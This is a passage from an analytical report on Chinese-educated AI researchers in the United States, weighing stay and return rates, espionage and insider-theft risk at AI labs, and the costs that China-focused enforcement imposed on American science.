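| Of those in the United States, first degree from China | 27% | 38% | Up 4 points since 2022 | About 35% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% | 68% |

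Ma and Yang use slightly different figures for where authors worked in 2022 (46 percent in the United States and 27 percent in China), but the trend is the same. American institutions have lost the large lead they had in 2019.

The two 2025 counts disagree on the share of US-based authors with a Chinese first degree. If Ma and Yang started from MacroPolo's 38 percent, their four-point rise puts the share at about 42 percent. The Economist's 35 percent would mean a small fall. Ma and Yang have the larger sample, but it isn't random. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains that they used self-reported career histories from OpenReview, the site that handles NeurIPS submissions, and traced authors with full histories. If Chinese graduates fill in their profiles more or less thoroughly than others, the estimate will be biased. The true share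 could be anywhere from 35 to about 42 percent, so it is hard to say whether it has risen since 2022.

NeurIPS is also an imperfect guide to American AI companies. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while much of the best American talent now works in secretive labs. Both would make China look stronger at the conference than it is in the field as a whole. The researchers with the most valuable secrets may therefore be the least likely to appear in the data.

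### Who stayed in the United States

The most direct evidence on departures comes from Sheehan and Zhuang. MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 authors who had a Chinese first degree and were affiliated with a US institution. In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang found 87 of them still at US institutions, ten at Chinese companies or universities, and three in other countries.

That means less than 2 percent a year left for China. The sample is small, so the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 percent, but even 79 percent is high for six years that included the pandemic and the China Initiative. Pay is probably one reason so many stayed. An analyst quoted in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) said Silicon Valley pay packages are often two or three times those at China's big technology firms.

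Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral work. More than half of those at companies worked for seven large firms, including Google, Meta and Nvidia.

The ten who left for China were unusually successful. Five became professors at leading universities, two took senior jobs at large technology companies, and two founded startups. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the strongest available for public download, and many American startups build on them. One person's lawful decision to go home can affect US-China competition more than the overall stay rate suggests.

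Government surveys show a similar pattern for science as a whole. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, estimates in *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026) that 83 percent of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were living in the United States in February 2023. The share was 85 percent among those who had graduated five years earlier. For computer and mathematical sciences, the agency combines all nationalities, and the stay rates for the same two periods are 75 and 76 percent. These figures don't reflect anything after February 2023, including the second Trump administration's visa policies.

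The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026) reports that 78.7 percent of Chinese doctoral graduates from 2020 to 2023 planned to stay in the United States, down from 82.7 percent of those from 2012 to 2015. Over the same period, the share of Indian graduates who planned to stay rose slightly. However, the share of Chinese graduates with a definite American job or postdoctoral post rose from 49 to 60 percent, so stay rates may not fall as much as stated plans did.

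### More researchers in China

The number of AI researchers in China can grow quickly even if hardly anyone leaves the United States, because many researchers in China never went abroad. The last row of the table includes them, so its rise from 37 to almost 70 percent in six years does not mean that 70 percent of Chinese researchers in America have gone home. Ma and Yang think more graduates are staying in China because its AI industry has plenty of jobs and American visas have become harder to get.

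The United States still gains more AI researchers than it loses. In the Carnegie sample, 2,145 more researchers work in the United States than earned their first degree there, while China has a net loss of 1,729. For each American-educated researcher working in China, 30 Chinese-educated researchers work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

Returns have increased too. The Economist found that 28 percent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with a foreign graduate degree were back in China in 2025, compared with 12 percent in 2019. This figure is not directly comparable with Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 percent, because The Economist's group includes graduates of British or Singaporean universities and people who returned to China without ever working abroad. Some of the increase may also reflect who keeps publishing, since researchers who join secretive American labs may stop appearing at NeurIPS,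 while those who become professors in Beijing have good reason to keep submitting papers.

The largest count of scientists returning to China covers all fields. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions analyzed the publications of 1.2 million scholars and counted 31 returnees in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. It defines a returnee as "an ethnically Chinese scientist whose affiliation shifts from overseas to China", according to Times Higher Education. The count therefore includes people who left countries other than the United States, and could include some who had never lived in China.

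A rise from 31 to 1,409 is too large for the definition alone to explain. But far more Chinese scientists were working abroad in 2022 than in 2004, so the number of returnees would have grown considerably even if each scientist had been no more likely to leave. The count also ends in 2022 and doesn't separate out AI researchers, so it can't show how many of them have returned in the past few years.

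### Why DeepSeek's authors answer a different question

A study of DeepSeek's researchers appears to contradict the high American stay rates. In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the 356 researchers credited on the company's seven main papers. They could trace the careers of 271, of whom 145 had only worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of them were now in China. Of all the researchers who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent had ended up in China.

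Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has a retention problem because "American institutions train researchers who leave". Their data show that some leave, but not what share, because their sample comes from DeepSeek's papers. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers study in the United States, 900 stay, and ten of the 100 who go home join DeepSeek. A sample drawn from DeepSeek's papers would include those ten, all in China, but probably few of the 900 who stayed at Google or Stanford, so it could suggest that everyone goes back. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by starting with people in the United States and then tracking where they went.

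Many DeepSeek authors with American experience had also spent little time in the country. According to a Hoover Institution summary of *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston 2025), 49 of 201 researchers had held an American research position, most of them for a year or less. In the study's 2026 update, only 13 had spent five years or more in the United States. Most of the 13 had returned to China, but the group is too small to show much about whether a long stay makes people more likely to settle.

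The DeepSeek data are much better evidence for the study's other conclusion, that China can now produce frontier researchers at home. More than half of the authors with known careers had no foreign affiliation. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, had a degree from outside China, so keeping all Chinese graduates of American universities in the US would not have prevented that team from forming.

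### Staff at particular labs

Information about individual labs is patchy and comes mostly from leaks. When Meta announced its superintelligence lab in June 2025, it named 11 new researchers. According to a memo described in Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, all were immigrants and seven were born in China. A column in the Indian newspaper Mint, available through Magzter, counted 12 recruits, eight of whom had graduated from universities in mainland China. The counts of seven and eight can both be right because the first is based on birthplace and the second on education.

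A longer, unofficial list of 44 people at the lab then circulated on X. NDTV reported that half were "from China" but did not explain whether this meant birth, education or citizenship. The list covers star recruits, whom Meta hired at great expense from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere, so it is weak evidence about the rest of Meta's AI staff. Three people familiar with those teams told Metz and Tan of a joke that newcomers need two languages, the company's programming language Hack and Mandarin.

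The Economist looked up 483 people credited with contributing to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That is less than half the share among American NeurIPS authors. The credits included people in marketing, design and management, so the share among researchers may well have been higher. Even so, the gap is a reason not to apply the conference figure to a company's whole workforce.

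### Changing jobs

In the best-known recent move from an American frontier lab to a Chinese company, researcher Yao Shunyu lawfully left OpenAI for Tencent in 2025 and became its chief AI scientist.

Another researcher whose name is written Yao Shunyu in English left Anthropic for Google at about the same time. Metz and Tan report that one reason he gave, in a blog post, was that Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. He wrote that he strongly disagreed with "the anti-China statements". He moved between two American labs, but anyone searching for departures by name alone could easily confuse him with the man who went to Tencent.

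### Citizenship, family and access

The conference studies do not record citizenship. MacroPolo calls 42 percent of the 2022 authors "foreign nationals" working in another country, but it classified them by where they took their first degree. The NCSES survey records citizenship only at graduation, and someone who has lived in the United States for ten years since then may have become a citizen.

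None of the sources has data on whether researchers have parents, siblings or children in China. A first degree from a Chinese university makes this more likely, but nobody has measured by how much, or how many of those relatives an official could use to pressure the researcher.

The studies also do not measure access to secrets. Nearly half of the researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who stayed in the US are professors, who would not normally have access to a company's model weights. By contrast, Linwei Ding could read confidential documents about Google's AI supercomputers as a software engineer, a job that does not require publishing at NeurIPS. A lab can check its own records to see who can open its most sensitive files, but it would have to ask those people whether they have close family in China.

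## How large are the risks?

The size of a risk depends on how likely an incident is and how much damage it would do. People arguing about espionage at AI companies often have different likelihoods in mind. The chance that somebody at a large lab is passing secrets to a foreign government may be considerable even if the chance that any one researcher is doing so is tiny.

No published study measures either chance for AI companies. The available studies cover all industries and count people whom the US government has caught spying or charged with stealing trade secrets. Their results depend on both who commits these crimes and where investigators look.

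### Spies by country of birth

The broadest count comes from *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), an analysis for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors immigration. The count covers 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019, including some who were awaiting trial or had fled, but leaves out hackers who worked from abroad.

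The definition of spying is very wide. More than half of these people had broken the Arms Export Control Act, and 281 of them had supplied buyers in Mexico, probably drug cartels and other criminals. Nowrasteh therefore also gives results without the arms cases.

| Country of birth | Identified spies | Chance per person per year | Spies without arms cases | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
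| United States | 583 | 1 in 13.1 million | 296 | 1 in 25.8 million |
| All other countries | 890 | 1 in 2.2 million | 374 | 1 in 5.3 million |
| China | 184 | 1 in 404,000 | 121 | 1 in 614,000 |
| Iran | 84 | 1 in 120,000 | 60 | 1 in 168,000 |
| Taiwan | 41 | 1 in 517,000 | 27 | 1 in 785,000 |
| Russia | 35 | 1 in 499,000 | 19 | 1 in 919,000 |
| India | 26 | 1 in 2.7 million | 14 | 1 in 5.1 million |

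By this measure, someone born in China was about 32 times as likely as someone born in the United States to become an identified spy in a given year, or 42 times if the arms cases are excluded. The chance was still extremely small for both groups.

The comparison is rough. For each foreign country, Nowrasteh added temporary arrivals to the resident population, so a tourist who came for two weeks counts as much as someone who stayed all year. This makes the rate for people born in China look lower than it was among residents. But the US-born population includes children, retired people and millions of workers without access to secrets, while many Chinese immigrants work in science and engineering. Some of the gap therefore reflects people's jobs rather than their birthplace. A fairer comparison would match people with similar access to secrets.

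A lab also can't apply these rates directly to its own researchers, because people who know how to train a frontier model are much more attractive targets than the average resident. At the annual rate of 1 in 614,000, an employer of 400 researchers born in China could expect one identified spy about every 1,500 years. The actual rate for such researchers is presumably higher, but the Cato data don't show how much higher.

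The results for ancestry were very different from those for birthplace. Only five of the US-born spies (0.9 percent) were of Chinese descent, slightly below US-born Chinese Americans' 1.1 percent share of the population. Five is a small number, but the result supports CSIS's claim that nationality helps predict espionage and ethnicity does not.

Many of the people who spied for China were not ethnically Chinese. Nowrasteh counted 276 people who acted for China or for buyers there. Of these, 99 were not ethnically Chinese, including 58 white Americans born in the United States and 19 Taiwanese, whom he treats as a separate ethnic group. His total of 276 may be somewhat too high, because he assumed that foreign-born spies worked for their home country unless something indicated otherwise. CSIS found that non-Chinese actors were responsible for only 10 percent of the cases in which it could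 identify who was responsible, but its list includes hackers and officials operating from China.

### Charges under the Economic Espionage Act

Trade secret prosecutions are closer to the risk an AI lab faces. Kim (2018), in *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, searched federal court records for cases under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers ordinary trade secret theft as well as theft for a foreign government, and found 136 cases with 187 defendants from 1997 to 2015. Court records rarely give defendants' race, so Kim inferred it from their names.

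The share of defendants with Chinese names was 17 percent up to 2009 and 52 percent afterward. Even so, the largest group of cases, 48 percent, concerned theft to benefit an American person or company, while 34 percent concerned theft for Chinese entities. Kim (2021), in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, extended the count to 2020 with the Committee of 100. By then there had been 190 cases, or about eight a year nationwide, and 46 percent of defendants were accused of stealing for China.

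Kim also compared how the cases ended. In the first study, prosecutors never proved a serious crime against 22 percent of Asian defendants, compared with 11 percent of those with Western names. These defendants were acquitted, had their charges dropped, or admitted only to making false statements and received probation. The update put the Asian figure at 26 percent and described such defendants as "falsely accused". The 2018 article, however, noted that someone prosecutors fail to convict may still be guilty.

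A higher failure rate could mean that prosecutors charge Asian suspects on weaker evidence. Fang and Li (2021) tested this in *Red Scare?* using 253 cases up to June 2021 and much the same method that GAO later applied to NIH's cases. If prosecutors demand equally strong evidence against everyone, they should lose about as often against one group as another, even if one group commits more crimes.

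Fang and Li found that defendants with Chinese names faced harsher indictments, but courts were more likely to dismiss their cases or acquit them, and convicted them on fewer counts. The stock prices of companies that had allegedly lost secrets also reacted less to news of the case when the defendant was of Chinese descent. Fang and Li concluded that prejudice may have influenced prosecutors' decisions. GAO found no significant difference between races in NIH's cases, so the problem may lie more with prosecutors than with the funding agency.

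Factors other than prejudice could also explain these outcomes. Economic espionage is harder to prove than theft, as prosecutors found in the case of Linwei Ding, and they bring that charge mainly in cases involving China. This could explain why defendants with Chinese names were convicted on fewer counts, but it is less convincing for cases that failed completely. Kim suggests that prosecutors may also charge some suspects early because they fear the suspects will flee to a country with no extradition treaty.

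### Missed cases and uneven scrutiny

These counts leave out spies who were never caught, so the true number of offenders is higher than the number identified. But if investigators scrutinize people with ties to China more than others, those people will make up too large a share of the offenders identified.

The number of undetected spies is hard to estimate. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025), FBI Director Christopher Wray said in January 2022 that more than 2,000 of the agency's investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology. That is far more than the number of prosecutions, but an investigation may involve a hacker in China, or may end with agents deciding that nothing happened. CSIS's list of 224 incidents leaves out more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese entities of stealing intellectual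 property. The Bureau, a news site, reported that Nicholas Eftimiades, who criticized Google's security in the Ding case, had compiled 855 cases of Chinese espionage. These totals differ so much partly because there is no standard definition of a case.

Evidence of heavier scrutiny is easier to find. Yang (2026) told the House committee on China that in 2020 a senior Justice Department official directed all 94 US attorneys' districts to bring cases of Chinese espionage or economic theft, with no apparent reason to think each district had any. Nowrasteh adds that American authorities may deal quietly with spies from friendly countries, such as France and Israel, which would make China's share look larger. The Department of Justice (2021) said about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state and around 60 percent of its trade secret cases had "at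 least some nexus to China". These percentages describe the department's caseload, and a case with some link to China may not involve theft on China's behalf.

Uneven scrutiny probably doesn't explain the whole gap in the Cato data. For it to explain the full 42-fold difference, investigators would have to be 42 times as likely to catch an offender born in China as one born in the United States. China also recruits more actively among its own citizens and emigrants than among other people, so some real difference is likely. Nobody knows the size of that difference or the number of undetected cases, so we can't assume that the biases from uneven scrutiny and undetected cases cancel out.

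### A hypothetical lab with 400 researchers

A small chance per person can still matter to a company, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a lab employs 400 researchers with family in China. Suppose each has the same chance of being compromised while working there (secretly passing the lab's secrets to a foreign government, willingly or under threat), and one person's case has no effect on anyone else's. The table gives the results for three chances chosen only for illustration.

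| Chance for each researcher | Chance of at least one case | Average number compromised | Average number excluded who were not compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 4 percent | 0.04 | 399.96 |
| 0.1 percent | 33 percent | 0.4 | 399.6 |
| 1 percent | 98 percent | 4 | 396 |

The second column is the chance that at least one of the 400 researchers is compromised, which equals one minus the chance that none is. In the middle row, each researcher has a 0.999 chance of not being compromised, so the chance that none is compromised is 0.999 to the power of 400, or about 0.67, which leaves 0.33. The last two columns show what the lab would achieve by excluding all 400.

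If 0.1 percent of researchers with family in China are compromised, the lab has a one-in-three chance of employing at least one of them, which any security team would take seriously. But excluding everyone with family in China would remove 999 innocent people for each compromised one. Even at 1 percent, when the lab almost certainly employs a compromised researcher, 99 of every 100 people excluded would be innocent. The lab as a whole can be at high risk even though having family in China is very weak evidence against any particular employee.

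The exclusion would also leave some risk. Suppose the lab has another 1,600 employees, each with a 0.01 percent chance, a tenth of the risk in the middle row. The chance of at least one case among all 2,000 is about 43 percent. Without the 400, it falls to 15 percent, assuming a foreign service would not shift its efforts to the remaining staff.

Cases are unlikely to be independent, because an intelligence service chooses its targets. Suppose the service has a 10 percent chance of targeting this lab, and that if it does, each of the 400 researchers has a 1 percent chance of being compromised. Each researcher's overall chance is still 0.1 percent, and the average number of cases is still 0.4. But the chance of at least one case drops from 33 percent to about 10 percent, and if the service does target the lab, it will compromise four people on average. Cases would also cluster if compromised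 researchers recruited their colleagues. But an officer who already has one good source may decide that a second isn't worth the risk.

### What one insider could take

The damage depends first on what an employee can access. Someone who copied a leading model's weights, or explained a successful training method in a single conversation, might do far more harm than Ding, who took 14,000 pages but no model weights.

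The best measurement of what industrial espionage can achieve comes from East Germany. Nowrasteh describes a study by the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, who matched reports from East German spies in the West to the industries they concerned. They estimated that without this spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the benefit came from relatively few pieces of information, and it was largest in industries where East Germany was already close to West Germany's level of technology.

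Both findings are worrying for AI labs, because a few sentences could contain a valuable idea and Chinese developers are close enough to the frontier to use it. But the East German gains did not last. Spying reduced the country's investment in its own research, and eventually its industry was too primitive to use what the spies brought home. Chinese AI companies have capable researchers, so they are less likely to have that problem.

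The skill of Chinese researchers also limits how much a theft can help them. If Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, a stolen method may save a few months of work that the researchers would have done anyway. Those months could still be very valuable if they came just before a major military or scientific advance, which is one reason estimates of the damage vary so much. Even for the whole US economy, estimates of the annual cost of economic espionage that Kim cited in 2018 ranged from $19 billion to $445 billion.

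### Hacking, distillation and open hiring

An insider does less additional harm if China can get the same knowledge in other ways, most obviously by hacking. In 2010 Google announced that Chinese attackers had stolen some of its source code after an employee clicked on a link in a message. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that a Chinese group called SweetSpecter had been trying to hack the company with similar deceptive emails since at least 2024.

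Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another company's model, doesn't require an insider or a break-in. Anthropic reported that Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, with MiniMax accounting for over 13 million of those exchanges. Just Security notes that Google documented similar attempts against its Gemini models, and that Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024.

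Mahmood argues that Chinese models trail American ones so consistently because their developers copy each new release. The steady gap is consistent with this explanation, but also with developers reading American papers, hiring experienced people and working things out for themselves. Chan told the House committee on China in written testimony that the distillation campaigns are serious, but that they can improve a model only to a limited extent and do not fully explain Chinese labs' progress. The labs' published papers contain innovations that American researchers recognize as real.

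An insider can also supply information that distillation can't. A model's answers reveal a good deal about what it can do but much less about how its developers trained it, and nothing about approaches they tried and abandoned.

For that kind of knowledge, hiring is the closest substitute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Mahmood quotes, warned in 2024 that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to hire away any researcher who knew the secrets. Mahmood treats this as an insider threat, but such an offer is legal and could tempt a researcher from the United States as easily as one from China. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI without needing stolen files.

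A lab should give up less to reduce the insider risk if China could learn the same things by hacking, distillation or hiring. Suppose that one compromised researcher would cost a lab $1 billion, and that each researcher has a 0.1 percent chance of being compromised. The expected loss is then $1 million per researcher. If China could have learned three-quarters of the same things in other ways, the insider adds only $250 million of damage, and the expected loss falls to $250,000. On purely financial grounds, excluding a researcher would make sense only if that person were worth less than $250,000 to the lab, and a leading AI researcher may well be worth more.

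The government might do this calculation differently. As Mahmood points out, much of the damage from a theft by a foreign state would fall on the country rather than the company, so a lab has too little incentive to prevent it. An insider can also make the other methods easier, for example by giving hackers a password. And if labs get better at stopping hackers and distillation, insiders will become more valuable to China.

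### The case for a large risk

The argument that the risk is large starts with the value of what labs hold. Feith told the House intelligence committee that labs hold the returns on hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and "potentially decisive strategic capabilities". He imagined a crisis over Taiwan in which China's army uses a model stolen from an American lab to attack US military networks. One theft could then matter more than hundreds of ordinary trade secret cases.

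The aviation industry also provides a strong precedent. From about 2013 to 2018, a Chinese intelligence officer, Yanjun Xu, recruited people inside aviation companies and coordinated hackers to steal engine designs from the United States and France. A federal jury convicted him in 2021. The case shows that Chinese intelligence has used insiders to obtain commercial technology it considers important, and it is reasonable to expect the same interest in AI.

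Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, calls insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage. The report, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, supports this with case histories, including attempted thefts of trade secrets by Thousand Talents recruits at General Electric and Coca-Cola. It also cites a *New York Times* report that 600 of the program's recruits worked for American companies in 2019. We can't calculate a theft rate from this evidence because nobody knows how many of the 600 took anything.

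The Gladstone report says that every American frontier lab has almost certainly been penetrated, but this judgment rests on one unnamed official. Mahmood repeats a joke from the same report, in which researchers called their company the leading Chinese AI lab because of all the spying. The joke shows that some employees worry about security, but it isn't evidence that they know of a spy.

The evidence doesn't fully support several of the more alarming arguments. Feith cites the jury's verdict that Ding was guilty of economic espionage, a verdict the judge overturned in August 2026. Mahmood writes that Ding collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers, but neither the indictment nor accounts of the trial describe any contact with one. Mahmood also infers that researchers with Chinese first degrees are probably Chinese nationals and have little choice but to obey Beijing. However, the degree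 data don't record citizenship, and some Chinese citizens abroad have refused officials' demands.

Shedd (2026) makes the largest claim about past damage, that a campaign of theft combined with foreign investment turned China from a $1.3 trillion economy in 2001 into one of nearly $21 trillion in 2025. Theft may have helped particular industries a great deal, but China's total growth also reflects trade, its own investment and hundreds of millions of workers, so the figures don't show how much came from stolen secrets.

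### The case for a limited risk

Yang accepts that the threat is real but objects that the government has spent much of its effort on disclosure forms when it should have concentrated on the "much smaller number" of cases that a foreign state directed. He gives no figure, and a count based on prosecutions would miss anyone who was never caught. His evidence about failed cases shows that investigators often suspected the wrong people, but it doesn't establish that few researchers were acting under a foreign state's direction.

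Sheehan and Zhuang provide better evidence about what the United States gains. They say that authors from China have contributed at least as much to top American AI research as authors from the United States. Sheehan told Metz and Tan that the US AI industry was "the biggest beneficiary of Chinese talent". Most of the researchers he and Zhuang followed stayed in the United States, which limits how much knowledge China gains when people return.

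Staying in the country does not prove that someone keeps secrets. A compromised employee who remained at a lab for ten years could pass on far more than one who left after two. Sheehan and Zhuang did not try to measure espionage, and their findings are more relevant to what the country loses by driving researchers away than to the chance that one of them is compromised.

Nowrasteh comes closest to weighing likelihood against cost and concludes that spying is not a large enough hazard to justify a ban on travel and immigration from China. The study's low rates support this conclusion for the general population, but they are less reassuring for a lab where one person might have access to a leading model's weights. Even a rare theft there could cause much more damage than a typical case in the data.

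Feith and Yang could both accept the middle row of the hypothetical table without changing their minds. Feith could point to the one-in-three chance that the lab has a compromised researcher, and Yang could point to the 999 innocent people the lab would exclude for each compromised researcher it caught.

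## What did enforcement cost American science?

After 2018, American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China won less federal money, and other scientists cited their new research less. Many scientists of Chinese origin said they were afraid. It is harder to tell how much of this came from investigations and prosecutions. In the same years, China was becoming a better place to do research, the pandemic disrupted laboratories everywhere, and American politics grew more hostile to China in ways that went well beyond law enforcement.

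### What scientists said

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest survey of these fears. Between December 2021 and March 2022, 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities answered an online questionnaire from AASF, which Asian American scholars had founded in response to Gang Chen's case. Forty-two percent were afraid of conducting research, 65 percent worried about collaborating with China, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. The study's figure of 72 percent who did not feel safe as researchers combines 51 percent who felt unsafe with 21 percent who were unsure.

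These figures are probably too high for Chinese-origin scientists as a whole. AASF distributed the questionnaire through its members and 11 professional associations, so the response rate is unknown. Scientists who felt the China Initiative had harmed them had more reason to reply, and respondents knew the survey's purpose. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that both problems would exaggerate the harm.

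They compare their results with a University of Michigan survey that invited 927 members of Asian and Chinese faculty associations at five universities. Of the 32 percent who replied, 59 percent felt unsafe, a share similar to that in the AASF survey, but only about a third had thought about moving to Asia, compared with nearly half in the AASF survey.

Asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent of respondents chose government investigations, but nearly as many, 65 percent, chose anti-Asian hate and violence. The link to enforcement is clearer in decisions about grants. Of the 445 people who intended to avoid federal funding, 84 percent feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. That fear was understandable because prosecutors had charged professors over forms, though few scientists ever faced charges.

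### Who left

To count actual departures, Xie and colleagues searched a database of scientific papers for authors with Chinese surnames whose first paper came from a US institution. They counted a scientist as leaving once the scientist published from China and stopped giving a US affiliation.

| Year | Engineering and computer science | Mathematics and physical science | Life science | Social science and other | Total |
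|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 85 | 193 | 192 | 20 | 490 |
| 2015 | 110 | 279 | 294 | 32 | 715 |
| 2018 | 196 | 416 | 393 | 57 | 1,062 |
| 2021 | 298 | 639 | 478 | 75 | 1,490 |

The study concludes that departures accelerated after the China Initiative began in late 2018. Total departures did rise by more in absolute numbers, but their percentage growth slowed, from 49 percent in the three years to 2018 to 40 percent in the next three. Growth after 2018 was slowest in the life sciences, at 22 percent, even though NIH was making its inquiries there. Travel restrictions during the pandemic may have held the later numbers down, and the total rose by 275 in 2021 alone.

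This count has no comparison group, so it can't show how many people would have left anyway. It may also include scientists who already held posts in both countries and gave up the American one when dual appointments became risky.

China's appeal was growing. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that China's scientific output more than doubled between 2018 and 2025, while citations to papers written entirely within China rose from about 15 percent below the world average to roughly level with it. According to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, nearly 10,000 scientists returned between 2004 and 2022, more than half of them from the United States. Relative to their less-cited colleagues, the most-cited Chinese scientists in America had become more likely to return than in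 2003, mostly because of a shift in chemistry.

A newer count covers the years after the China Initiative ended. Hu Xijin (2026), a Chinese commentator relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, cites preliminary figures from researchers at Princeton and Harvard showing that 668 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts gave up their US affiliations between 2022 and 2026 for ones in other countries, including China. The *Journal* interviewed one of them, the Harvard statistician Jun Liu, who accepted an offer from Tsinghua University shortly before the 2024 election. The pay was no better, but he could be near his mother and build a new department. He also complained about anti-Chinese feeling in the United States, and said he had to cancel joint projects with Harvard colleagues after the move.

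### Song-Chun Zhu

The best-known AI researcher in this debate is Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision specialist who directed a research center at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Xie and colleagues present him as an example of the scientists who left because of the China Initiative. They say he announced in 2019 that he planned to return to China, and that an article then circulated on Chinese social media thanking Donald Trump for sending scientists like him home.

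The article shows how people in China interpreted Zhu's move, but it isn't evidence of his reasons. South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun to return to China from US* linked his appointment to Beijing's ambition to lead the world in AI. Peking University's *Song-Chun Zhu* lists him as head of both the university's AI institute and the separate Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, beginning in 2020. The chance to run two institutes could attract a senior researcher even if they didn't fear the FBI. American policy may have contributed to Zhu's decision, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it did.

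Another AI researcher, Guo-Jun Qi, said he was drawn to the "free-spirited atmosphere" at Westlake University in Hangzhou, according to Ling's *AI expert Guo-Jun Qi leaves US for China*. A scientist starting a job in China has little reason to criticize the new employer, so such statements may leave something out.

### Scientists who stayed

Most scientists with Chinese ties stayed in the United States, and the studies of their work are more careful about causation. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared two groups of American biomedical scientists: 35,140 who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 whose foreign coauthors were all in other countries. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over the same years. If the groups were following similar trends before NIH's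 inquiries began, a gap that opens afterward may be due to the inquiries.

Starting in 2019, scientists with Chinese collaborators published about 2 percent fewer biomedical papers than the comparison group, and citations to their papers fell by about 10 percent relative to that group. Few scientists moved abroad, so departures for China can't explain much of the decline.

The pandemic is a more serious problem, because a lockdown in Wuhan would hurt a scientist with partners there more than one with partners in Munich. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022), found that the decline was already significant in 2019. This weakens the pandemic explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a paper published in 2019 collects many of its citations in 2020 and 2021. The decline was also larger in fields that relied more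 on NIH money, which is more convincing evidence because the pandemic alone would not obviously explain it.

The lost citations may partly reflect a smaller audience in China rather than weaker research. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found that scientists in China began citing American research less after 2016, and Americans with Chinese coauthors presumably had more readers there to lose. But Flynn and colleagues also found, in data that end in 2019, that researchers in the United States with Chinese names became 8 to 11 percent less productive.

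The harm extended well beyond the people NIH investigated. Jia and colleagues found no difference between universities with publicly reported investigations and others. Of the 12 scientists they interviewed, two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of these had all but closed the lab. Others had never been investigated but felt they had to choose between federal grants and their Chinese partners, because any reporting mistake might attract scrutiny.

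*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares two matched groups of US-based scientists in computing and other fields. The first is 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues, and the second is 13,685 similar scientists who had collaborated only with other countries. After 2019, the first group received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the second. Because this measure tracks only whether scientists publish, it would miss someone who moved to Beijing and kept writing papers, and it might count someone who joined a secretive AI company as a loss.

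Scientists could reduce their losses by changing topics, but this did little to protect junior researchers or those of Asian descent. In sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, scientists who switched topics lost even more.

The funding gap could mean that these scientists applied less often or that reviewers rejected them more often. The AASF survey supports the first explanation. *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026) supports the second. In this experiment, US policymakers and scientists evaluated research proposals that were identical except that a key collaborator was in either China or Germany. Both groups were less willing to support the proposals with a collaborator in China, and more likely to attach conditions when they did. Neither the pandemic nor China's appeal can explain that difference,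 but the experiment does not show that enforcement caused this reluctance. Some participants may have judged that working with China carried more risk.

### Students who went elsewhere

Students' choices are the clearest test of whether China's appeal explains the losses, because students who avoided the United States could go to either China or a third country. Flynn and colleagues used public CVs to follow 129,223 people who began science and engineering doctorates between 2008 and 2019. After 2016, students with Chinese names became 15 percent less likely to enroll in the United States, relative to other students, and the drop was larger among graduates of top universities. Measured in percentage points, the rise in their enrollment in other English-speaking countries was almost two-thirds the size of the American drop. They did not become more likely to enroll in China.

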